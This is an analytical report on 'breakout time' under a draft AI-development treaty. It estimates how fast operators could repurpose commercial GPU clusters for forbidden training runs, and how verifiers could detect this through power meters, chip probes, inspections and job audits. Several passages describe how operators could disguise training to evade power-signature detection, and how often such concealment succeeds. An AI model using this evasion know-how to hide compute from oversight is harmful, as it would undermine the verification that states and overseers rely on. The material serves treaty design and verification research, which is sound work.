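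The head start is much larger if the operator has a new training technique that works on a finished model. Fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model with further training, typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites estimates that a single such technique usually improves a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute.

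Suppose an operator fine-tunes a 10^24 FLOP model with another 10^22 FLOP, or 1 percent of its original training compute, and the result performs like a 10^25 FLOP model. About 99 percent of the total compute would have gone into the existing weights, and the fine-tuning run would stay within the draft treaty's monitoring threshold. The separate 10^23 FLOP limit restrains the largest models more, since 1 percent of Grok 4's training compute is 50 times that limit. The tenfold gain may not extend to abilities other than those tested, and Epoch AI warns that there is too little public data on this kind of training to establish a trend.

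An operator without access to a stronger model's weights can instead train its own model on the stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. In an early example cited by Epoch AI, a small language model called DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities for 3 percent of its training compute. Distillation could help a secret programme catch up with a paused rival, but overtaking the rival would take further research or training.

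Distillation requires only customer access to a model. Best AI Tools' *China's theft of American AI tech is becoming more brazen* reports that Anthropic accused leading Chinese laboratories of using 24,000 fake accounts to collect answers from its model Claude, in over 16 million exchanges. A company that runs a commercial cluster would not need fake accounts, because it could save its own model's answers to customers.

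Existing weights are also harder to control than enriched uranium. Iran could comply with the JCPOA's stock cap by shipping uranium abroad, but no treaty can remove every copy of weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Building a bomb uses up uranium, but training a new model from existing weights leaves the originals intact.

### How quickly the compute requirement falls

The compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls over time because developers keep finding better algorithms and data, while the amount of uranium needed for a given bomb design stays the same. The fall in compute is usually called algorithmic progress, although Epoch AI thinks that data may account for most of it.

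The best-known estimate, by Ho and colleagues (2024), covers the initial training of models from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common scale of ability and compares their training compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures ability by the length of tasks models can complete. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given level of ability with less compute than any before them.

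| Source | Yearly reduction in compute for the same ability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, in Epoch AI | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | About 3.5-fold | – |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 (95%) |
| Epoch AI, overall judgement | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |
| MIRI, forecast for the following year | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |

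MIRI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how it averages across levels. Such calculations often rest on only a handful of models. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone gives a reduction of more than 200-million-fold a year.

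Distillation also inflates estimates of algorithmic progress, because analysts usually count only the compute that went into the smaller model and not the compute that went into the larger model it copies. A breakout estimate that combines a head start from distillation with one of these rates would partly count the same saving twice.

If the compute requirement falls by a factor of a each year, it falls by a factor of k in ln(k)/ln(a) years. The next table applies this formula to the draft treaty's limits, counting from when the original model was trained.

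| Yearly reduction | Grok 4's ability for 10^24 FLOP (k = 500) | A 10^24 FLOP model's ability for 10^22 FLOP (k = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 9.0 years | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 5.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 2.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 50-fold | 1.6 years | 1.2 years |

At Epoch AI's central rate, a developer could match Grok 4, released in July 2025, by early 2028 without exceeding the ban's limit. At a rate of twofold a year, that would not be possible until 2034. A fixed limit might therefore remain meaningful for less than two years or for most of a decade.

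The slower rates may be more relevant to a state confined to small runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. At small scales they could account for less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest came from methods that help more as runs get larger. The transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Epoch AI calculates from the paper an overall rate of 2.23-fold a year at 10^23 FLOP, which is between the draft treaty's two thresholds. But the paper's experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP and did not cover improvements in fine-tuning.

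All these rates come from years when research was unrestricted. The draft treaty would ban research that makes general models more capable. Limits on chips might also slow progress, because researchers need computation to test new algorithms, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out. But a single discovery can still have a large effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold, about two years' progress at the threefold rate.

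Their draft lets the head of the treaty's technical body change the FLOP limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. A lower limit would also cover smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to fail first in the search for hidden clusters.

If the finish line is a capability, a state may even reach it sooner by waiting. Suppose that it spends s years on research before training, and that the compute requirement falls at a continuous rate g = ln(a). The total time is then

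$$T = s + \frac{W e^{-gs}}{r}$$

Waiting produces the model sooner only if W/r, the time the run would take today, is longer than 1/g, which is about 11 months at threefold progress a year and five months at tenfold. Sixteen H100s would take two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. With tenfold progress, their owner could wait eight months, train for a little over five, and have an equally capable model after 13 months. The run would use only about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the ban's threshold, although it would still need approval.

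### Models that speed up research

A better AI model can help develop the next one, whereas enriched uranium doesn't make centrifuges spin faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models when this feedback would keep accelerating with no additional chips or human researchers. AI would have to take over more kinds of research task, because progress would otherwise stall on the tasks that only people can do. It would also have to do more research per unit of computation, because the same chips would be spread over more tasks.

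Both kinds of improvement have to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Tadepalli expresses each as a ratio that must exceed 1, and estimates 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. The acceleration sustains itself in 49 percent of simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency improves, with a central estimate of about 2.5-fold a year and a range from 1.5 to 7.5. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds the data weak and calls for efficiency estimates at several scales of training.

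Tadepalli's model leaves out the computation needed to train new models and run experiments. Epoch AI tentatively expects a shortage of this computation to hold back any runaway acceleration. But even a modest speed-up would make breakout time harder to estimate, because W would shrink during the breakout.

Automated AI research would also weaken the distinction between training and inference on which monitoring depends. Barnett notes that models that can automate AI research could make rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. The operator of a cluster licensed only for inference could have its models search for better training methods, and so reduce W before starting a forbidden run. Scher and colleagues therefore want development to stop before anyone builds models that can automate AI research. According to Tadepalli, AI companies were already reporting by October 2026 that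 AI had sped up their research.

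## How fast a commercial cluster could start and finish a frontier run

For a limit set in FLOP, P is the time an operator needs to convert the cluster, and W/r is the time the run takes. A short formula and fairly good public data give the run time. Conversion time is harder to estimate because the public evidence covers only some of the steps.

### Customers and contracts

The closest real case is Colossus 1 in Memphis, which xAI built for training and Anthropic now uses to serve customers. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company built the site in 122 days, then took 92 more to double it to 200,000 GPUs in a single interconnected cluster. In May 2026 SpaceX, the current owner, leased all of it to Anthropic, which expected to have more than 220,000 GPUs "within the month" for its paying subscribers. SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), gave a slightly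 slower schedule, with capacity ramping up over May and June.

This conversion went in the opposite direction and probably took longer than a breakout would, because a new company had to bring in its own software and security. An operator breaking out would already control the machines. A month is therefore a reasonable upper estimate for a site with a training network.

Taking customers off the chips is the quickest step. The operator stops accepting new requests, finishes or moves the ones in progress, and loads a different program. *OServe* (2026) describes software that, when rearranging a serving cluster, lets short requests finish where they are and moves long ones over fast links. Reloading a large model from scratch takes minutes. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek serves users from all its nodes (groups of chips that work as a unit) during the day and gives some of them to research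 and training at night, according to a DeepSeek text reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. That daily routine would make little sense if each switch took more than an hour or two.

Some of the capacity is idle anyway. In the traffic that *ROSE* (2026) analyses, the peak request rate is 1.7 times the daily average, so a company with just enough chips for the peak would leave about 41 percent of its capacity unused. *DeltaServe* (2026) reports 40 percent for a production workload at the software company Nutanix. But a large training run can't easily use this slack, because its chips work in step and one that is busy with a customer's request delays all the others. An operator in a hurry would instead stop serving customers from whole sections of the cluster.

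Ending existing contracts could take longer than the technical work. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reports Musk as saying that either side can end the Colossus lease with 90 days' notice after an initial 180 days. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term because "we might need the compute back". A government that had decided to break a treaty would be unlikely to wait out the notice period. It would lose the rent, which is $1.25 billion a month for the Anthropic deal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Although that would be a large loss for a company, it would matter little to a state that thinks it is racing for a decisive weapon.

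### The network

Conversion depends most on whether the cluster has a fast internal network. During training, many copies of the model process different data, and after every step they have to combine their corrections to the weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that each step for a model with 671 billion weights produces about 1.3 terabytes of corrections, which every node must send and receive. At roughly ten seconds a step, that is on the order of 10^11 bytes per second. A node that serves customers exchanges only their questions and the model's answers, about 10^6 bytes per second.

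An owner who wanted only to serve customers could therefore save money by using a much slower network between nodes. Many serving clusters have a fast network anyway. *OServe* relies on high-speed links to move weights between serving GPUs, and DeepSeek serves its models from machines that it also uses for training. Operators of such sites might need a day to change settings and check the links, though that is an estimate.

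At a site with a slow network, the owner would have to buy and install switches and cables for tens of thousands of chips. That might take two to eight months, judging by how long whole new sites take. xAI needed three to four months for each stage of Colossus, including power and cooling. Positron AI, which makes inference servers, says that modular data centres can go from land and power to serving users in 90 to 120 days (Knight, 2026, *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment*). Building a new training cluster could therefore be as quick as refitting an old serving site. The old site's chips may also be unsuitable for training. Positron's servers, for example, use commodity memory, which might be too slow to train efficiently.

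Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that verifiers exclude sites that cannot support a large run and concentrate on the rest. They warn that this is risky, because several sites with about 5,000 chips each might do a large run together. The total for a big site can also be misleading, because Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as one data centre, whether or not the owner has networked them together.

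### Data, software, tests and staff

An operator that already has a cleaned text dataset would need hours to transfer it to the cluster, or perhaps two days with checks. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). At two bytes a token, that is about 30 terabytes, which a single 100-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in 40 minutes. A dataset ten times as large would take under seven hours. Collecting and filtering a new dataset could take months, but it doesn't require the cluster.

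Leading laboratories already have the software. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on three different families of chips, so moving its training code to a serving cluster with any of those chips should take days at most. But another company often owns the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and Epoch AI thinks that most AI computing capacity probably doesn't go to frontier laboratories. At a guess, a cloud company that only hosts machines might need two to six weeks to get training code running well at scale, and two to eight weeks to bring in people who have done it before. A state could shorten both times by ordering a laboratory to bring its code and staff to the cluster.

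Before a large run, engineers test the hardware and try the training program at a smaller scale. Repeating a known recipe might take one day to two weeks of tests, and a new one could take far more. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. If a breakout needed experiments in the same proportion, they would more than double the total work.

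Scheduling software makes the handover between training jobs routine. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* describes how the research institute gives jobs time budgets and rotates them on the same GPUs to keep the hardware busy. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and R&D. An agreement that let laboratories continue permitted research would therefore leave many chips already set up for training, which would need almost no conversion.

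| Step | Site built for training | Site built only for inference | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving customers | Hours | Hours | DeepSeek's nightly switch |
| Network | Up to 1 day | 2–8 months | Estimate, partly from construction times |
| Data and storage | Hours to 2 days | Hours to 1 week | Estimate |
| Training software | Up to 3 days | 2–6 weeks | Estimate |
| Staff | Already there | 2–8 weeks | Estimate |
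| Test runs | 1 day to 2 weeks | 1–4 weeks | Estimate |
| All steps, with overlap | 2 days to 1 month | 10 weeks to 9 months | Estimate |

An operator can prepare the data, code and staff before changing anything on the cluster, just as Iran could have worked on the other parts of a bomb before diverting any uranium. Only moving customers off, changing the network and testing at full scale have to happen on the declared machines. If a laboratory is well prepared, the run might start only two or three days after the first change visible to outsiders.

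### Calculating the running time

The time for the run itself is

$$t = \frac{C}{N \times p \times u}$$

where C is the total FLOP, N the number of H100-equivalents, p the peak speed of one H100 (989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision) and u the utilisation, the share of that peak that the run achieves. With 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40 percent utilisation, the cluster performs about 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. It passes 10^24 FLOP in 7 hours and 5 × 10^26 in 146 days.

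DeepSeek-V3 provides a check on the 40 percent. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and training takes about six FLOP per active parameter per token, so the run took

$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

DeepSeek reports 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. Dividing the run's computation by the chips' peak output over those hours gives a utilisation of 33 percent. On 100,000 H100s, the formula gives 23 hours for this run at 40 percent utilisation and 28 hours at DeepSeek's 33 percent, so the 40 percent assumption is slightly optimistic.

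In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a 2025 model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run, but laboratories no longer publish enough for outsiders to be sure. Epoch AI finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Continuing that trend from Grok 4 gives about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. *My picture of the present in AI*, a page on the forum LessWrong, gives a lower estimate of about 10^27 for Anthropic's Mythos and for an OpenAI model code-named Spud. Its calculation uses 300 megawatts of chips running for three months at 40 percent utilisation with 8-bit arithmetic, which gives 1.3 × 10^27. This is only a rough guide because it assumes that each company spent a plausible share of its power on one run.

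The largest sites have grown quickly too. In late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, also in Memphis, had 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene had 1,019,000, and the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle had 818,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one of China's largest sites, which has about 81,000. The table assumes 40 percent utilisation and no interruptions.

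| Cluster | H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 8.7 hours | 181 days | 470 days |
| Round figure | 100,000 | 7.0 hours | 146 days | 380 days |
| New Carlisle | 818,000 | 52 minutes | 18 days | 46 days |
| Round figure, close to Abilene | 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 15 days | 38 days |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 29 minutes | 10 days | 26 days |

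Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training in about ten days if its owner stopped everything else and had networked all the buildings together. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, similarly calculated that the largest data centre in December 2025 could have done more than 20 training runs a month on the scale of the older model GPT-4.

The capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, the time the largest site needs to reach any fixed compute limit will halve every seven months. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, enough to repeat Grok 4's training in four days. An operator trying to match an unrestricted frontier would need longer each year, because the largest runs have grown fivefold a year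 and the largest sites only about 3.3-fold.

The length of ordinary commercial runs is a poor guide to how fast a cluster could finish a frontier run. Epoch AI collected training times for 38 models released after 2020 and found that frontier runs were getting longer, a trend it thinks may stop around 2027. Companies can spread a run over months on part of their hardware while the rest serves customers. An operator trying to finish before being detected would put as many chips as possible on one run.

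### Faster arithmetic

Chips can work faster with less precise numbers. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8-bit precision, twice its 16-bit speed, so an 8-bit run could in principle take half as long. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent utilisation at 8-bit precision when they calculate costs for their draft treaty, which gives 2.5 times the speed per chip used in the table. At that speed, one million H100-equivalents would perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about six days.

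The gain may be smaller in practice. DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplication in 8-bit, but its overall speed was only a third of the 16-bit peak, or a sixth of the 8-bit peak. Frontier laboratories may have done better since.

Precision also affects how to count chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit speed, whereas the draft treaty uses 16-bit speed. Both methods give the same number for chips that, like the H100, are twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips are more than twice as fast in 8-bit, so counting them by 8-bit speed would overstate how fast they could do a 16-bit run.

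### Failures

With enough chips, something is always breaking. Because the chips work in step, one failure can halt the whole run until engineers or software replace the faulty part and reload the last saved copy. If each chip fails once every m hours on average and each failure costs L hours, the running time becomes

$$t' = t\left(1 + \frac{N L}{m}\right)$$

Suppose that each chip fails once in 50,000 hours and each failure delays the run by five minutes. With 100,000 chips, there are two failures an hour, which lengthens the run by 17 percent. With a million chips, there are twenty an hour, which adds 100 minutes of delay to each hour of useful work. Grok 4's training would then take 39 days on the larger cluster, compared with 15 if no chips failed. The larger cluster would finish only about 4.4 times as fast as the smaller one, despite having ten times as many chips.

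The effect depends strongly on L. If the software can recover in one minute, the same run takes about 20 days. For the same total computing power, a site with newer, more powerful chips also has fewer chips that can fail. Colossus 1's roughly 220,000 GPUs count as about 280,000 H100-equivalents. If New Carlisle uses Amazon's Trainium 2, it would have more chips than its total in H100-equivalents, since each chip has about two-thirds of an H100's speed.

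### Why a small run can't finish in minutes

A 10^24 FLOP run on a million H100-equivalents could not realistically finish in the calculated 42 minutes. Training is a sequence of steps, and each step starts from the weights the last one produced. Extra chips let the operator process more data in each step, but beyond a certain amount, more data barely improves each update to the weights.

At ten seconds a step, 42 minutes allows only about 250 steps, and training a large language model usually takes tens of thousands or more. Even if an operator could cut a 10^24 FLOP run to 20,000 steps of one second each, it would take five and a half hours. With 50,000 two-second steps, it would take 28 hours. These step counts are estimates, but they show that once a site has around 100,000 H100-equivalents, more chips hardly speed up a run of this size. Breakout time for such a low limit is therefore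 mostly conversion time.

### Reinforcement learning

Modern training has a further stage, reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. An operator that skipped this stage would exceed the FLOP limit but might not have a very useful model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI considered its large GPT-4.5 model worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic.

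Generating the attempts is inference, so serving hardware suits it well. *ROSE* runs the attempts on GPUs that are still serving customers, by keeping both models in memory and sharing each chip between them. When its developers replayed a day of real traffic on eight GPUs, serving used only 18.9 percent of the processor capacity on average. They rejected the simpler approach of reassigning whole GPUs whenever traffic fell, because it could not use the spare capacity safely. An operator could therefore begin the reinforcement learning part of a forbidden run without moving customers, and do much of it at sites with slow networks.

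Reinforcement learning probably takes longer per FLOP, however, because chips tend to spend more time waiting when they generate text. Suppose that a third of a run's FLOP go to reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilisation, and the rest runs at 40 percent. Overall utilisation is then 20 percent, and the run takes twice as long as it would at 40 percent throughout. The rounds of attempts and updates must also happen in sequence. If the model needs 500 rounds, and the longest attempt in each takes an hour, the stage lasts three weeks on any number of chips. These numbers are illustrative, but tasks that take a model hours to complete are now common.

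### Starting from existing weights

Fine-tuning an existing model shortens both parts of the breakout. One percent of Grok 4's training compute is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take 35 hours on 100,000 H100-equivalents and three and a half hours on a million. The draft treaty's limit for further training of existing models, 10^23 FLOP, would take 42 minutes on the smaller cluster. The real times would probably be longer, as with any short run, because of the number of training steps.

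Conversion may also be unnecessary. *DeltaServe* cites two earlier systems that fine-tuned models on serving GPUs while answering customers within target response times. These systems used a low-compute method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, so they show only that light modification is possible during normal service. More extensive training would need more of the cluster.

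By contrast, continuing from Grok 4's weights to a total of 10^27 FLOP would still take a million H100-equivalents about 15 days.

### Low, central and high cases

The last two tables combine these effects. Each H100-equivalent counts as one chip, and in the central and high cases each chip fails on average once every 50,000 hours. In the central case, a fifth of the chips are in reserve or serving customers, and the speed per chip is close to what DeepSeek achieved. The high case uses the 20 percent utilisation from the reinforcement learning example.

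| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the site's chips in the run | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Utilisation | 50% of 8-bit peak | 40% of 16-bit peak | 20% of 16-bit peak |
| Time lost per failure | None | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| Shortest time for a 10^24 FLOP run | 6 hours | 28 hours | 3.5 days |
| Conversion, site built for training | 2 days | 1 week | 1 month |
| Conversion, site built only for inference | 10 weeks | 4 months | 9 months |

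The low case assumes that everything goes well and the high case that everything goes badly, so most real attempts would fall between them. A laboratory with a tested recipe could be faster than the central case, but an operator without one could be much slower, because none of the cases includes the experiments needed to develop a new model.

| Forbidden run | Site | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
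| 10^24 FLOP | 100,000 or 1 million H100-equivalents, built for training | 2 days | 8 days | 33 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 100,000, built for training | 60 days | 195 days | 566 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1 million, built for training | 8 days | 30 days | 128 days |
| 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 1 million, built for training | 17 days | 67 days | 284 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1 million, built only for inference | 76 days | 143 days | 368 days |

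## How quickly monitors could notice

In the central estimate, a laboratory with one million H100-equivalents would need about 30 days to repeat Grok 4's training and eight days to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP. At a declared cluster the verifier knows where the chips are, so the detection latency D depends on how quickly it can tell that they have switched from serving customers to training a model. Sensors could probably raise an alarm within minutes if the operator did nothing to hide the run, and within a day in most cases if the operator tried to hide it. These estimates come from simulations and from experiments on a few chips, because researchers have not yet tested the methods at a full-size data centre.

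### What training looks like from outside

Chips in a large training run alternate between computing corrections to the model's weights, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging those corrections, which takes less. The cycle repeats roughly once a second, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls regularly. When a site serves customers, requests arrive at random and the software regroups them at every step, so the power draw fluctuates irregularly.

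The traffic between chips differs even more, by a factor of about 100,000 in the earlier estimate.

According to Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, training also takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference. This is because computing the corrections takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the model forwards. But a single snapshot of a chip's activity can't reliably distinguish training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari examined 286 inference set-ups, chosen as difficult cases, and 35 percent had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in the range typical of training. Detectors therefore have to look at how signals change over time.

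The operator's own records provide a different kind of evidence. Under a scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, the operator keeps a register of every job, and the verifier reruns parts of those jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, the declared job really happened. Suppose that a tenth of the recorded segments are false and that a rerun always exposes a false one. The chance that n randomly chosen segments include at least one false one is

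$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^n$$

which reaches 99 percent at 44 segments. However, a true record of one job doesn't rule out another job that the operator left out. The verifier also has to add up the chip-hours of all the declared jobs and check that too few remain for a forbidden run.

### Inspectors, meters, taps and chip records

The table compares four ways to monitor a declared cluster. It draws on Scher and Thiergart and on *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study of how states could check compliance. The times for inspectors, network taps and job records are estimates.

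| Method | Time to a first warning | What the operator must accept | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Hours if they live on site, otherwise until the next visit | Visitors, and perhaps access to code | That the operator shows them the real system |
| Power meters | Seconds to a day | Sensors on power cables | The meter and its seals |
| Network taps | Seconds to minutes in principle | Devices that copy traffic between chips | The tap, and that it covers the links that matter |
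| On-chip records | Seconds for live readings, a day or more for job records | Logs of activity, and perhaps of code and data | The chip's design, maker and software |

Inspections need no new technology and could start immediately. They work best where conversion requires visible changes. Refitting a site that has a slow network would take months, so even monthly visits would probably reveal it. At a site already built for training, a visitor would see the same racks and cables before and after the switch. To detect it, inspectors would need to examine the jobs running there, whose code and weights may be among a government's most closely guarded secrets.

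To make inspections more useful at such sites, Scher and Thiergart propose that the operator divide the cluster into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The slow links could carry text to and from customers but not the corrections that chips exchange during a large training run. Inspectors could then check the cabling, in person and with cameras, without examining the code. The limit would also lengthen the preparation time P, because the operator would have to restore the fast network before a breakout. The limit's main drawback is that it might rule out services that use images or video.

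Network taps reveal much more than power meters, but they are harder to build. Baker and colleagues write that capturing all the traffic between chips would require changes to proprietary hardware, some of which is in the same package as the chip. Simpler taps further from the chips would miss part of the traffic. Encryption would make any tap useless unless the operator shared the key.

On-chip records could be the most precise source, because the chip can log what it ran. But the verifier would have to trust a complex product that the other side or its supplier may have designed. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in security features of Intel and AMD processors. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

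Power meters reveal the least about the operator's business, and the verifier can own them. Staff can also provide evidence through interviews or whistleblowing. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, so a secret run might involve many people who could report it. These methods are ready to use, but nobody can predict how long a whistleblower would take to come forward.

Few of the more technical tools are ready. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could take less than two years to design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor, which would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. Kimpson, Baker and Graham wrote in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (October 2026) that tamper-resistant ways to read a chip's counters, and monitoring software that can prove it is unaltered, did not yet exist. An agreement signed now would therefore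 have to start with inspectors, cameras and power meters.

### Detecting training from a site's power supply

A single meter on a whole site's power supply would be the least intrusive sensor. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulations to test whether it would be enough to detect a large training run. They compared sites where such a run took 90 percent of the power available for AI work with sites where inference took that share. At both kinds of site, four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the remaining 10 percent.

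The obvious test is to look for a strong fluctuation at one fixed frequency. It fails because the rhythm of a real run drifts, since every chip waits for the slowest one and chips overheat or slow down for other reasons. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a method from sonar that follows a signal as its frequency changes. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it measures the strength of the fluctuation at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

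$$V = \frac{1}{N}\max_{k_1,\dots,k_N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_{k_j,j} - \lambda\sum_{j=2}^{N}|k_j-k_{j-1}|\right]$$

Here N is the number of frames, k_j is the frequency chosen in frame j, and L is the logarithm of the strength at that frequency relative to the frame's median. The penalty λ, set to 1, discourages large jumps in frequency. A training run scores high because one slowly moving frequency stands out in frame after frame. Inference scores low because its strongest frequency jumps at random.

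The alarm threshold was set to give false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute windows without the large run. When the operator did not try to hide the run, the method detected every run with a steady or moderately drifting rhythm, and 96 percent of runs at the largest drift tested. A fixed-frequency test detected 98 percent of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23 percent at a drift of 0.4 cycles per second.

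The meter can be fairly ordinary, but it has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. A meter that filters out fast fluctuations before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second.

A false-alarm rate of 1 percent is still too high for continuous use. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a compliant site would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows into one decision about the run. They compare the score of each window with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows that contain no large run:

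$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of those windows scoring at least as high}}{5001}, \qquad e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

The procedure multiplies the e values as the windows accumulate and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. If the site is compliant and the windows are independent, the chance of a false alarm is at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without the large run, the procedure raised three false alarms.

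Under this formula, a window that scores higher than all 5,000 comparison windows has an e of about 35. The e values of two such windows multiply to about 1,250, so an obvious training run could trigger the alarm after ten minutes.

A real verifier would have to restart the calculation regularly. Each compliant window multiplies the product by about 0.82 on average, so after weeks of compliant operation the product would be so small that a new run would take a long time to raise it to 1,000. Restarting every day would solve this, but each restart adds another one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm. Across 100 sites, daily restarts would produce about one false alarm every ten days.

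Operators can disguise training, but among the disguises whose effects on training researchers have measured, the most effective make it slower or less efficient. Under the strongest concealment that Kimpson and colleagues tested, their procedure flagged 44 percent of 200 simulated runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. In 25 of the runs, the evidence did not build up over time, so longer observation would probably not have helped. With this concealment, the operator needed 93 percent more compute to get an equally good model, or 81 percent more after tuning the training settings.

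At a site with one million H100-equivalents, concealment would raise the central estimate of the breakout time for repeating Grok 4's training from 30 days to about 51. It might therefore delay the alarm by hours but give other states three more weeks to respond, unless the run was among the one in eight that escaped detection. However, the 93 percent comes from training a language model with only 30 million weights, and the figure might be quite different for a frontier model.

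The detection rates are also uncertain because all the power data are simulated. Companies rarely share power measurements from whole sites. The simulated training runs follow a published model based on measurements of real hardware, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference model themselves and have not checked it against a real site. If real inference has a steadier rhythm than they assumed, the false-alarm rate would be higher. They suggest a verifier could set the threshold using recordings from the same site, made when it was known that no training was running.

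The simulated runs also took between 0.7 and 2 seconds per step. The earlier estimate of network traffic for a model with 671 billion weights assumed about ten seconds per step, which is slower than any rhythm the method searches for. The verifier could search for slower rhythms, but it would need longer frames and probably longer recordings, so an alarm may take more than ten minutes for the largest models.

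### Measurements on real chips

Sensors closer to the chips are faster. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, including an idle chip. Their software told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power draw when the chip updated the weights.

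The verifier can own this probe, so the operator can't falsify its readings through software. But someone has to install probes inside the servers and probably guard them. For a site with hundreds of thousands of chips, that would be a large project even if the verifier monitored only a sample.

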